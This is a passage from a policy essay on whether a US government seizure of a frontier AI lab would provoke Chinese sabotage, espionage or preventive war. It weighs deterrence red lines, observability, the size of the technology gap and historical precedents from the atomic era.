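Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the probability of a preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. In the RAND version, as quoted by Clark, they say the odds are highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Few governments are likely to be confident of all these things. Uncertainty can make leaders fear the worst, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, but it may also discourage them from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

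Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. After a successful American project, the United States would therefore be the more likely attacker, trying to stop China from catching up. The United States held an atomic monopoly for four years without attacking the Soviet Union, which is some evidence against this. But Chinese leaders might remember that American officials later discussed bombing China's nuclear plants, and prepare for an attack that the United States was not planning.

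### Would a seizure identify the target?

MAIM requires a red line, a step that rivals have said they will not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. Abecassis objects that AI takes over research gradually, so there would be no single day when an attack was clearly justified, and foreign governments could not see the change from outside. Those governments might threaten sabotage to get inspections, but without inspections they would not know when to make the threat.

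Rival states could easily see a seizure, because it would have a date, an address and probably a presidential announcement. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, many of them spread over several sites. A foreign intelligence service could more easily watch one national project. If the government had also closed the lab to customers, sabotage would no longer risk shutting down hospitals and banks that used its models.

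But knowing where a lab is does not reveal what it is doing. Arnold worries about false alarms, such as a rival concluding that a state is close to superintelligence when it is only buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. A seizure meant to halt a dangerous model could cause an even worse false alarm. Beijing would see soldiers, secrecy and a large data centre still drawing power, and might attack a lab that had already stopped development. If the staff were trying to contain the model, the attack could ruin that work.

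State ownership would give Beijing more reason to attack the lab, because Beijing would see it as a greater threat (second row of the table). It would also make an attack riskier, because attacking the American government is more likely to lead to war than attacking a company (fourth row). Beijing would therefore probably prefer quiet interference that Washington could not trace, or could pretend not to notice.

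Spying could reduce the danger of sabotage. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that stealing weights is itself a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. If Beijing expected to obtain a copy of the model, *q* might fall from 30 to 15 per cent, and the expected gain from sabotage in the second row would fall from 15 to 7.5, less than the cost. Excellent security at a seized lab could therefore make an attack more likely.

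That is a reason to let inspectors see some of what spies would otherwise look for, but a poor reason to leave security weak, since thieves might copy a dangerous model and lose control of it. Abecassis would also move the red line to something outsiders can see well before anyone has a superintelligence, such as advanced chipmaking or the concentration of computing power.

### Three months behind or several years

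Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American models in early December 2026. A rival that close has good engineers who can quickly use whatever its spies steal. It may think it can win, which is the third exception in *The Manhattan Trap*. It also has valuable labs, which the United States could sabotage in return.

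Such a rival would probably steal first and keep sabotage small. A delay that looks useless to Abecassis could help the rival a great deal, because a four-month delay at the American lab would more than close a three-month gap. The rival would be most tempted near the end of a race, when Washington would also be watching most carefully.

The three-month figure could mislead Beijing, however. It compares public models, and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that a lab's best model may not be public. A gap of the same length could also come to matter more. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old speed.

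A country several years behind gains little from a short delay, and may lack the chips to run a stolen model or the people to improve it. It also has less to lose if others retaliate against its labs. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best work. Its leaders would have to be sure enough of the danger to risk nuclear destruction, so Burdette and Demelash's low estimate seems more plausible.

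A country that far behind could instead seek a treaty, rely on its nuclear weapons, or spy for years while it built up its own industry. In August 1945 Stalin was about four years from a bomb and had a powerful army in Europe. He increased his spying and began to build a bomb rather than attack the United States.
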